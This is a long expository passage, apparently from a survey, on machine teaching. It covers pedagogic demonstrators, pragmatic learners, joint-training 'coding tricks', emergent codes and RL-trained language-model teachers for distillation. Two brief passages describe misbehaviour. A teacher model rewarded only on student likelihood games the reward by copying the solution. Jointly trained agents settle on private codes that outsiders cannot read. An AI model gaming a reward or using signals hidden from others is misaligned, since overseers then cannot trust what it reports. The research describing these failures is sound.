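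### When a shared return pays for teaching

With a shared return, a lesson is worthwhile only if the student will use it for long enough. Suppose the demonstrator loses two points by showing the robot the cupboard. The jar is empty on one morning in twenty, and on those mornings a robot that knows about the cupboard earns five points more, so the lesson adds a quarter of a point per morning on average. The table compares a demonstrator that shares the robot's later return with one that gets a fixed bonus of five points for the lesson.

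| Mornings the robot will work | Value of the lesson | Demonstrator's net gain, shared return | Demonstrator's net gain, fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 25 | 23 | 3 |

The bonus overstates the lesson's value if the robot will work fewer than 20 mornings, and below eight it rewards a lesson that isn't worth giving. Beyond 20 mornings it understates the value. With 100 mornings ahead, a more thorough lesson that sacrificed ten points would still be well worth giving, but the demonstrator with the bonus would not give it. If the return is already shared, adding the bonus counts the same benefit twice.

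Discounting gives later rewards less weight in the demonstrator's total. With γ at 0.9 per morning, the robot has to work for at least 21 mornings before the lesson makes up for the two points it loses. With γ at 0.8, the lesson never makes up for them, because the discounted gains from all the later mornings add up to only one point.

A shared return also gives the demonstrator no reason to teach knowledge that wouldn't change what the student does. The robot in the paperclip example makes 90 staples whether it thinks θ is 0.1 or 0.3, so a demonstrator that shares its return gains nothing by teaching it the correct value. A bonus for accurate beliefs would reward the demonstrator for doing so. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) treats these as two versions of the same game, one that rewards both players for what the robot later achieves and one that rewards them for how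 accurately it infers the reward function.

The explicit bonus is more practical because it can arrive as soon as the student's belief or test score changes. A shared return arrives late and also reflects everything else that affected the task, which makes credit assignment harder. The demonstrator may also find it easier to earn a shared return by doing the work itself than by teaching.

### Agents that learned to ask and to inform

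In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents using only a shared return. The agents had ten steps to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. Collecting one kind of object earned a point, and collecting the other lost a point. Only one agent, the principal, knew which kind earned points. Neither agent received its rewards until the game was over, so the other agent, the assistant, had to work out the target by watching the principal.

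In one version the principal could move freely, and in the other each of its moves lost the pair 0.4 points.

| | Free moves: total | Free moves: earned by assistant | Costly moves: total | Costly moves: earned by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| With the trained assistant | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
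| With an assistant told the target | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When moves carried no penalty, the principal did most of the collecting, and the assistant helped once it had worked out the target. The assistant did nearly all of the work when moves were penalized. It inferred the target from a single move by the principal in one recorded game, and from the principal staying still in another. The pair shared the same return in both versions, but the principal had a strong reason to leave the work to its student only when moves were penalized.

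In other versions, the agents communicated differently. When each agent could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant walked along with the principal until it saw the principal make a choice that revealed the target. In a small L-shaped corridor with one object, the assistant already knew the target half the time, so the principal had less reason to volunteer information. When the assistant didn't know, it moved into the principal's view, which served as a question. The principal answered by stepping towards the object only if it was worth collecting.

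Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with a person. Ten people who were unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the assistant, a statistically significant gain. A pair of trained agents scored 4.6.

In 12% of the games with people, the assistant consistently collected the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average score was 4.7, which suggests that the assistant's main problem was understanding people rather than coordinating with them, although excluding failures would improve any average score. The researchers attribute the failures to the assistant having adapted to the habits of the principal it trained with. They didn't train a principal with an additional bonus for the assistant's learning, so the study can't show whether that bonus would improve teaching.

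### A student who expects a lesson

In the paperclip example the robot took the human's choice for ordinary expert behaviour. A pragmatic student also considers that the demonstrator may have chosen its performance in order to teach. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations, where h is the idea to teach and d is the example or demonstration:

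P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_student(h | d)^α

P_student(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher chooses examples using the earlier formula for showing, and the student interprets each example by inferring which idea would have led a teacher to choose it. The teacher's and student's equations depend on each other. One way to solve them is to start with a literal student, work out the best teacher for that student, then the best student for that teacher, and repeat until neither changes. There can be several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this process reaches.

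Suppose the robot is learning where it is allowed to get coffee. The rule is either "only the jar" or "the jar or the cupboard". Taking coffee from the jar fits both rules, but taking it from the cupboard fits only the second. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, work through a case with the same structure, with α at 1 and both rules equally likely. They measure success by the probability that the student infers the intended rule, averaged over the rules.

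| Round | Student's belief in "only the jar" after seeing the jar | Chance that a teacher of the wider rule shows the cupboard | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By the end, the student learns from what the teacher leaves out, reasoning that the teacher would have shown the cupboard if it were allowed. A machine teacher that always picks the best example for a literal student succeeds only three quarters of the time here, because no example would tell a literal student "only the jar".

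Yang and colleagues proved when this reasoning can work perfectly, for cases with as many examples as ideas. There has to be exactly one way to pair every idea with a different example that fits it. If both demonstrations fitted both rules equally well, the chance of success would stay at one half however long the players reasoned. The perfect result also requires some examples to be impossible under some ideas. If a person restricted to the jar went to the cupboard by mistake 2% of the time, the limit on the chance of success in this example would fall from 1 to 0.78.

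Shafto and colleagues tested the two equations on 73 students with a guessing game. Teachers saw a rectangle and marked two points to help somebody guess it. They mostly put inside points near the rectangle's corners and outside points close to its edges, as the model predicts. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew tight rectangles with the inside points in the corners, unlike learners who chose which points to ask about.

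The two groups of learners therefore saw different points, which may explain part of the difference. Also, a computer program had placed the points, not a teacher, yet people still drew conclusions from how helpfully the points seemed to have been chosen.

### What each side adds

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built a pragmatic student that learns by gradient descent, as neural networks do. The teacher sees a batch of 20 examples and picks the one that should bring the student closest to the target. An ordinary student with parameters v just learns from that example. The teacher-aware student makes a larger update:

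new v = v − ηg − 2βη² (g − ḡ)

Here g is the gradient of the student's error on the chosen example, and η is the step size. The student also estimates how likely the teacher was to choose each example in the batch, and ḡ is the average gradient weighted by those probabilities. In the student's model of the teacher, β sets how carefully the teacher chooses. The last term moves the student further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from those the teacher passed over. If the student gave the chosen example a probability near 1, g is close to ḡ and the term is close to zero. In the experiments β was around 10,000 and η was 0.001, which gives the difference between g and ḡ about 20 times the weight of the ordinary update.

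Yuan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a teacher-aware student makes at least as much progress at each step as an ordinary one. In practice, it learned much faster in regression, image classification and inferring rewards, even when it could compare the example the teacher chose with only one other.

The teacher-aware student also learned faster from people, who taught it the rewards on a small map by picking the most helpful of ten arrows, though not as fast as from the machine teacher it was designed for. When the teacher picked at random, the student gained nothing from being teacher-aware, because it treated random choices as informative. The teacher didn't have to be helpful, as long as the student knew how it chose. With a negative β, the student could learn even from a teacher who always picked the least helpful example.

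Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, measured what the demonstrator and the student each contribute. In their simulation, robot arms arranged three blocks into any of 35 configurations. Suppose the red and green blocks are together and the goal is to put the blue block next to the green one. Moving the blue block to them leaves it unclear whether the goal involves the green block or the red one. A pedagogical demonstrator moves the green block to the blue one instead.

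Before any student was involved, this demonstrator was trained with an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. In situations where two goals could be confused, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary demonstrator. The student guessed the goal of each demonstration and kept only the demonstrations it guessed correctly. The table shows the student's rate of inferring the goal multiplied by its rate of reaching goals, averaged over five training runs.

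| Demonstrator and student | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, changing the student helped more than twice as much as changing the demonstrator. Changing the demonstrator helped more when there were 1,000 demonstrations per goal, but the best pair of demonstrator and student was then only 0.12 ahead of the ordinary pair.

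However, "pragmatic" has an unusual meaning in this experiment. The student received the same kind of extra reward as the demonstrator, for making its goals recognisable from its movements. It had no model of the demonstrator and didn't assume anyone was teaching it, which is why it could gain so much from an ordinary demonstrator. The result shows the value of a student that is good at recognising goals, but doesn't show how much a student gains from knowing it is being taught.

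### When nobody was teaching

The main objection to pragmatic students is that people often do a task without trying to teach it. A robot that sees someone use the jar all week may conclude that the cupboard is forbidden, when the person didn't need the cupboard because the jar never ran out.

Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never less harmful than the opposite one, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. An acting person does the task as if alone, and a teaching person chooses demonstrations for a literal robot. Then

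U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(acting, literal) ≥ U(acting, pragmatic)

Each inequality follows from a definition. The first holds because the pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a person who is teaching. The second holds because teaching is at least as good as just acting when the robot is literal. The third holds because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a person who is just acting.

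The earlier example of the corridor and the cupboard shows how large the difference can be. The robot has to judge whether the person wants the supplies checked or only the coffee delivered. A person who is just acting usually takes the corridor in either case, while a person teaching with α = 5 takes the detour 97% of the time if they want the supplies checked. The robot's error is (1 − b)², where b is its belief in the true goal after one trip. A robot that never watched would stay at even odds, with an error of 0.25.

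| Average error over both goals | Person teaching | Person just acting |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.01 | 0.39 |

A pragmatic robot watching someone who is just acting does worse than one that never watched. After seeing the person take the corridor, it is 97% sure that they don't want the supplies checked, although someone who does want them checked takes the corridor four times out of five. Which robot is the better choice depends on how many people teach, so the proof doesn't show that it is always the literal one. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot has the lower average error if more than about 63% of people teach.

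Milli and Dragan then used the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on coloured tiles. As expected, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pragmatic robot also lost its advantage with people who were teaching, which was the situation it was designed for. The literal robot was slightly more accurate with them, though not significantly so.

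Part of the reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary model for only 70% of people. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. This was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also depart from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that mixed teaching and acting didn't help, even though that model predicted people's behaviour much better.

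A model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. In the researchers' constructed example, the model that predicts less well badly underestimates how often one action occurs, but that action reveals the goal anyway. It is more accurate about the only ambiguous action, so a student using it infers goals better.

The second inequality is reassuring for a designer who can train the demonstrator but doesn't know who will watch it. A demonstrator designed to teach literal students does at least as well with them as one that just acts. Designing the demonstrator for pragmatic students is riskier, because a literal student will miss whatever it conveys by leaving something out.

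### Can the person correct the robot?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each has one more to place, and the person goes first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced one loses a point.

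Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants A. Someone who wants A puts a block at the side, but someone who wants B and is just acting does the same half the time. A literal robot that sees a block at the side raises its belief in A only to one third, so it puts its own block on top and builds B. If the person starts on top instead, the result is also B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the person has no way to get shape A.

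A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top, because that leaves even a literal robot in no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean A. With a 20% chance of A, the average scores are:

| | Person signals | Person just acts |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |

This fits Milli and Dragan's ranking, so the reply doesn't overturn their theorem. It adds that the person can do something about the pragmatic robot's mistakes but not the literal robot's. Someone who wants B and sees the pragmatic robot get it wrong can start on top next time without losing anything, while someone who wants A can't get it from the literal robot whatever they do.

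Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if each goal leads to a different action and signalling carries no penalty. The trip past the cupboard doesn't meet the second condition because it takes two extra steps. They tested the method in simulation with two shapes, and haven't yet shown that people would discover the signal.

Pragmatic students may also be slow to change when their assumption is wrong. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models on instructions that left out a detail. One speaker expected the listener to fill it in from context, and another meant everything literally. With the first speaker, the models chose the interpretation that context suggested in 89% to 98% of cases. With the literal speaker, GPT still chose it 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, even though feedback showed that it was often wrong.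 Claude chose it in 92.4% of cases with both speakers, although it rated its certainty about incomplete instructions lower with the literal one. In a related experiment, some people also kept choosing the contextual interpretation and only became less confident.

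## Private codes and lessons that work for new students

A learning-speed reward doesn't by itself produce lessons that other students could follow. If a designer trains a teacher and a student together, the reward depends only on how fast that one student learns, so any signal the two settle on will earn it, even one unrelated to the task. The result can be a private code that means nothing to others. A pragmatic student also relies on an understanding with its teacher, but unlike a private code, which can start from anything, that understanding starts from what a demonstration would mean to someone who wasn't expecting a lesson.

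Suppose a robot is learning which cups can go in the dishwasher. It knows the rule is one of four: only blue cups, only large ones, only plain ones or only ones with handles. The demonstrator teaches by loading cups from a shelf with four places. In an ordinary lesson, it loads two cups that share just one of these properties, such as a large, plain blue mug with a handle and a small, patterned blue beaker without one. That leaves "only blue cups" as the only possible rule.

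A pair trained together can convey the rule with one cup instead of two. The demonstrator takes its first cup from the leftmost place if the rule is "blue", from the next place if the rule is "large", and so on, whatever cup is there. Because this code is faster, a reward for speed favours it over the ordinary lesson. But if the rule is "blue" and the leftmost cup is small and red, a new student who sees the demonstrator load it will wrongly conclude that the rule can't be "blue". There are 24 ways to match four places to four rules, and all of them earn the same reward, so a pair trained separately would probably end up with a different code.

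Machine teaching researchers call these solutions "coding tricks". Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, list several conditions that theorists have proposed to rule them out. One is that the student must still learn if someone adds more examples to the teacher's. If a bystander loaded another blue cup first, the ordinary lesson would still work but the code would fail. Another condition is that the lesson must work with the examples in any order.

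### Training the student before the teacher

Milli and colleagues changed the training instead. They used two neural networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher picks an example of a concept, the student guesses the concept, and the teacher sees the guess before picking the next example. In joint training, both networks keep adjusting to reduce the student's error. The teacher could then show a giraffe to mean "dog" and a hippo to mean "Siamese cat", and the student would make no mistakes if it adopted the same scheme.

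Their alternative has two steps:

1. Train the student on random examples that really belong to each concept.
2. Freeze the student, and train the teacher to pick the examples that teach it best.

The researchers tried both methods on four kinds of concept. They let the teacher give two examples each time and compared its choices with those a sensible person would make.

| Concept | Sensible pair of examples | Student trained first | Joint training |
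|---|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Points at opposite corners | Close to the corners | No clear pattern |
| Lines of two typical lengths | One line of each length | Close to the two lengths | No clear pattern |
| Images with a certain size, colour, shape or border | Two images with only the required properties in common | 87% of pairs | 0% of pairs |
| A group of apes, parrots or cats | Two animals whose smallest shared group is the target | 100% of pairs | At most 20% of pairs |

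Random pairs of images shared the required properties and no others 36% of the time, so the examples from joint training were less sensible than randomly chosen ones. But the jointly trained students still learned reasonably well. With the rectangles, students from both kinds of training could infer the concept from two points, so the problem could not be detected from the student's score.

Training the student first works because it fixes what each example means before the teacher has any influence. The student has seen dogs labelled as dogs but never a giraffe labelled as one, so a giraffe will make it guess something else, and because the student is frozen, the teacher can't change that. The teacher can improve its score only by using the meanings the student already has. In the rectangle task, the student had seen only points inside the rectangle, so it guessed rectangles that contained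 every point it saw. The teacher learned, without being told, to keep its points inside, because a point outside would have stretched the student's guess too far. The most useful of the remaining points are opposite corners.

The student also has to stay frozen. When Milli and colleagues trained the student first and then trained both networks together, the examples were no easier to interpret than after joint training from the start. Presumably the old meanings drifted once the student could change to suit the teacher. Retraining each network in response to the other for more rounds didn't make the examples clearer than one round had.

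They then tried the teacher's examples on people. In the line-length task, 60 people each saw two example lines for each of ten concepts and rated how likely five other lines were to belong. A concept counted as right only if all five ratings were on the correct side of the scale. People who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples. In the image task, 80 people sorted new images into those that fitted the concept and those that didn't. The teacher's examples raised their accuracy from 71% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%.

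Both differences were statistically significant, but they are small beside the near-perfect match with sensible strategies in the last two rows of the table. Milli and colleagues think people's expectations differed from the student network's. Many seemed to assume one typical length, somewhere between the two lines they had seen, and in the other task they paid too much attention to colour. The teacher's choices were better than random ones, but neither experiment showed people the examples from joint training, so we can't tell how much better the choices are than a private code.

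### Replacing the student

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019), the teacher and student keep adapting to each other, but the teacher keeps getting new students. The teacher, or speaker, sees one of 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, and sends a two-letter message. The student, or listener, sees the message and five objects, and both earn a point if it picks the object the teacher saw. The letters mean nothing at first, so the pair has to invent a code.

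In one version, the speaker and a single listener trained together for 300,000 steps. In the other, a new, untrained listener replaced the previous one every 6,000 steps, so the speaker worked with 50 listeners in turn. Both kinds of speaker reached a success rate of about 97%. The researchers then froze each speaker and measured how fast 30 new listeners learned its code. On average, the new listeners learned faster from speakers that had worked with many listeners. When a speaker trained with a single listener, its code became harder to teach as training went on.

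Replacing the listener also made the codes more regular. Li and Bowling measured this by topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects have similar messages and equals 1 for a perfectly regular code. It rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without. In one unusually regular code, which scored 0.97, the first letter gave the colour and the second almost always gave the shape. A listener that has learned the messages for a black circle and a blue square can work out the message for a black square. In a separate test, listeners learned a perfectly regular code much faster than codes that assigned the same messages to objects at random.

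The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times, so the gap between 0.59 and 0.51 is reliable, but the average code was still far from regular. The effect also depended on how the researchers replaced the listeners. With ten listeners at once, similarity stayed at about 0.56 when they were replaced one at a time, and rose to 0.59 again when all ten were replaced together.

Li and Bowling had expected a large and varied group to help, but they think the shock of losing a listener matters instead. When the only listener leaves, success drops to 20%, the same as guessing, but when one of ten leaves, it drops only to about 82%. The training included a small bonus for varying the messages, which has more influence when the speaker is receiving little reward, so a shock leads the speaker to try new messages. When the researchers halved the bonus, replacing the listener had too little effect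 to be useful.

This makes the experiment indirect evidence for a learning-speed reward. The speaker earned points for correct guesses in the current round, and its updates gave no credit for making the listener improve sooner. Rewarding a teacher over a student's whole training, as in Kim and colleagues' sessions, would directly favor codes that are easy to learn. The teacher might then need less of a shock, though this experiment didn't test that.

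### Reward the speed of students the teacher hasn't met

Both experiments support measuring L on students that the teacher hasn't met. In the dishwasher example, the code teaches the familiar student with one cup but leads a new student to the wrong answer, so the ordinary lesson earns a higher reward when new students take the test. New test questions aren't enough, because a trained pair can use its code with cups that neither has seen.

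The two methods address different problems. Li and Bowling's new listeners had thousands of steps to learn each code, so the speaker's code had to be learnable but didn't need to mean anything to them beforehand. Even in the regular code, a person could not guess that "hc" stands for a blue circle. Milli and colleagues' student already had meanings for the examples, so the teacher had to use those meanings. If people will watch a demonstrator for only a few minutes, the students in its training should already understand ordinary performances, and their scores should count from the first lesson. Otherwise the demonstrator can spend the early lessons teaching its code and still earn most of the reward.

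New students of the same design may also share quirks that the teacher can exploit. This is a reason to vary the students, as Xu and colleagues did with their simulated ones. Woodward and colleagues' assistant, which trained with a single principal, had a similar problem when it worked with people.

### Showing and telling

Demonstrations leave less room for private codes than messages do, because each one has to be a real performance of the task. That restriction may also limit how much demonstrations can teach. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) compared the two using pairs of neural networks that started with no language.

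In Yu and colleagues' game, each colour and shape is worth a number of points that only the teacher knows, and the student must choose the most valuable of three objects. One kind of teacher sends a message of ten symbols from an invented vocabulary of 80, and the other shows the student two of the choices it would make itself. Yu and colleagues made the game harder by increasing the colours and shapes from three of each to six, which raised the number of possible sets of values from 36 to 518,400.

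With three of each, demonstration worked better on sets of values that hadn't come up in training. The pairs that used messages did just as well on the familiar sets but had largely memorised them. As the game got harder, messages overtook demonstrations, whose performance declined while that of messages held up fairly well. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of general facts worth conveying, such as "red is good". Messages also worked better when the pairs trained on only a small share of the possible sets.

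In another experiment, with four colours and four shapes, demonstrations chosen by the teacher worked better than the same number chosen at random. But Yu and colleagues trained each teacher with its student and tested the same pair. The teacher could therefore use its selection of demonstrations as a code, even though every demonstration showed a real choice. The results show which channel a pair can learn to use, but not which would teach a new student faster.

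People already share a language, so a message can work with a stranger if both can see what it refers to. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), a learner steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds at a time, collecting objects whose value depended on shape and colour. After each round, a teacher who knew the values either sent text messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Some teachers could see the shapes and colours, but others saw only the number of points each object was worth. The table gives the learners' average final scores for 164 pairs.

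| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only points |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Learners without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours helped almost not at all. Those teachers couldn't write "pink circles are best", so they described where the good objects had been, which was little use in the next round. A teacher who demonstrates doesn't need to know what the learner sees. Similarly, telling a robot that the spare coffee is behind the red tin doesn't help if its camera can't distinguish colours, but opening the cupboard in front of it does.

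Messages work better than demonstrations when the rule is complicated and both people see the same features. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used rules that ranged from a single property, such as "blue objects are good", to combinations of three. Among the 208 pairs who finished the first experiment, messages conveyed the rules more accurately, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the objects' features from the teacher made messages much less effective but had little effect on demonstrations, as in the 2020 study.

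Rewarding demonstrators for the learner's score may not be enough to make them teach. In the 2020 experiment, their bonus depended only on that score, not on their own points, so they could have picked up a bad object just to show that it was bad. Most of them played as well as they could instead. When they played less than perfectly, the researchers found no clear teaching strategy behind it. In the second experiment of 2023, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score for that round.

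This differs from Ho and colleagues' result with coloured tiles, where people showing the task took extra steps to teach it. One possible reason is that eight seconds left little time for anything else. Another is that an efficient performance was already a fairly good lesson here, since it showed several valuable objects at once. Either way, learners had to work out most of the task themselves. With the more complicated rules in 2023, observers found the game hard even though the demonstrators found it easy.

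### From an artificial student to chess grandmasters

Designers who train demonstrators on artificial students need to know whether the resulting lessons help people. The best-known test comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that strong human players didn't yet have. They used another network's learning to decide which of these ideas were worth teaching, but they didn't reward AlphaZero itself for teaching.

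They first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguish the line of play it prefers from the lines it rejects. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and the positions where the pattern favours AlphaZero's choice serve as examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than a fifth of those positions. They trained it on the finished version's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

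Students learned faster from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought them to a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of playing against itself. This teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them too well, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

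Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of these concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
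| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn into advancing, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king just enough to make it worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

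Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these results would have a standard error of at least 0.32 across the concepts. The gain may well still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the reported error implies.

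Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and name several other possible explanations for its result. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided them at random. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. The study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, which would have helped to separate these effects.

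The study also can't show that the artificial student was good at choosing lessons for people, because the grandmasters studied only concepts that the student had managed to learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that what an AI system can learn may differ from what people can. The student was also unusually similar to its teacher, with the same design and much of the same training, so it may have found some ideas easy that a person would not. To find out whether it chose well, researchers would have to teach people some of the concepts it failed to learn and see whether they fail too.

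## Language models rewarded for what their students learn

Developers usually teach a language model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers. Many then train other models, called students, on its worked solutions, a practice known as distillation. The solutions serve as demonstrations, though the model wasn't rewarded for how well students learn from them. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) point out that such a model may write solutions that are hard to learn from. For example, some solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 include suggestions to check a step on a calculator, which the student doesn't have.

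Models that solve problems better are not reliably better teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters often produced weaker students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. The right teacher also depended on the student. DeepSeek-R1's solutions often helped a 3-billion-parameter student little, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher's solutions could be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student.

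*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%), one of which was also rewarded for brevity. The student reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the concise one, probably because the short solutions left out steps that a smaller model needs. A correct solution can therefore be unsuitable for a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures how well a correct solution suits a student by giving the student the first part and counting how often it reaches the right answer from there.

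### Rewarding an explanation

Cetin and colleagues trained what they call Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, which don't have to solve anything. The training has four steps:

1. The teacher reads a question together with its full solution, and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other.
2. A program puts the explanation between the question and the solution, as if it were the student's own reasoning.
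3. A student model reads the result and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), given what comes before it.
4. The teacher receives a reward calculated from those probabilities, and reinforcement learning makes explanations with high rewards more likely.

Because every explanation gets a score, the teacher can start improving at once, unlike a model rewarded only for correct answers.

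The reward has two terms:

reward = A − λB

A measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the explanation. It is the average log probability the student assigns to the solution's tokens, plus α times the lowest one. B measures how surprising the explanation is to a student who has seen only the question. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions across the explanation's tokens, plus α times the largest one. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

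If the teacher gives a token a probability close to 1 and the student gives it probability p, the divergence is about −log p. This is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 6.9 when p is 1/1000.

One training problem shows why the reward needs both terms. The task is to work out how many sheets of paper a printer needs for N pages, with two pages to a sheet. The solution is to add one to N, divide by two and round down. If the reward were A alone, the teacher could repeat the solution as its explanation. Language models readily repeat text they have just read, so the student would predict the solution almost perfectly without having seen how to find it.

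B makes this a bad strategy, since a student who has seen only the question would not expect the formula right away. An explanation that tries five pages, gets 2.5 and rounds up to three consists of steps the student might have taken itself. But B alone would be no better than A alone, because the teacher could then write whatever the student found most natural, even if it didn't lead to the solution.

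Including the largest divergence stops the teacher from hiding a hard step in a long text. Suppose an explanation has 100 tokens, one with a divergence of 6.9 and the rest with zero. The average is 0.069. Adding 100 more tokens with zero divergence would halve the average without making the hard step any easier. The largest divergence would still be 6.9, and multiplied by α it would add 0.069 in both cases.

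Cetin and colleagues removed these parts in turn, each time training a new teacher and training new students on its explanations. The scores are averages over three tests: the 2024 AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Teacher's reward | Explanations | Students' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's | 49.50 |
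| Without the lowest and largest values | Almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's, with many repeated steps | 47.43 |
| Without B | Copies of the solution | 34.10 |
| No teacher | – | 39.17 |

Training on the copied solutions left students five points worse than no training at all.

### A small teacher against a large one

Cetin and colleagues compared unedited explanations from their 7-billion-parameter teacher with DeepSeek-R1 solutions that another language model had tidied up. Both sets covered the same questions, and the students were models from the Qwen2.5 family.

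| Student's size | Number of examples | Average score before training | After DeepSeek-R1's solutions | After the small teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 39.17 | 42.37 | 47.43 |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | 39.17 | 46.60 | 49.50 |
| 32 billion | 1,000 | 53.23 | 65.60 | 71.37 |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | 53.23 | 71.47 | 73.23 |

The gap between 49.50 and 46.60 is small. Each student answered every question once, and the gap comes from one AIME problem, four MATH problems and about nine science questions. The difference could be chance, but the small teacher is ahead in all four rows.

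The rewarded teacher's lead is largest with few examples, which is the best evidence here that students learned faster. The smaller student did slightly better with 1,000 of that teacher's explanations than with 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

The small teacher still relied on DeepSeek-R1. Before the reinforcement learning, it trained briefly on some of the tidied solutions, and the student that supplied its reward had trained on them too. The method also needs a known solution to every problem.

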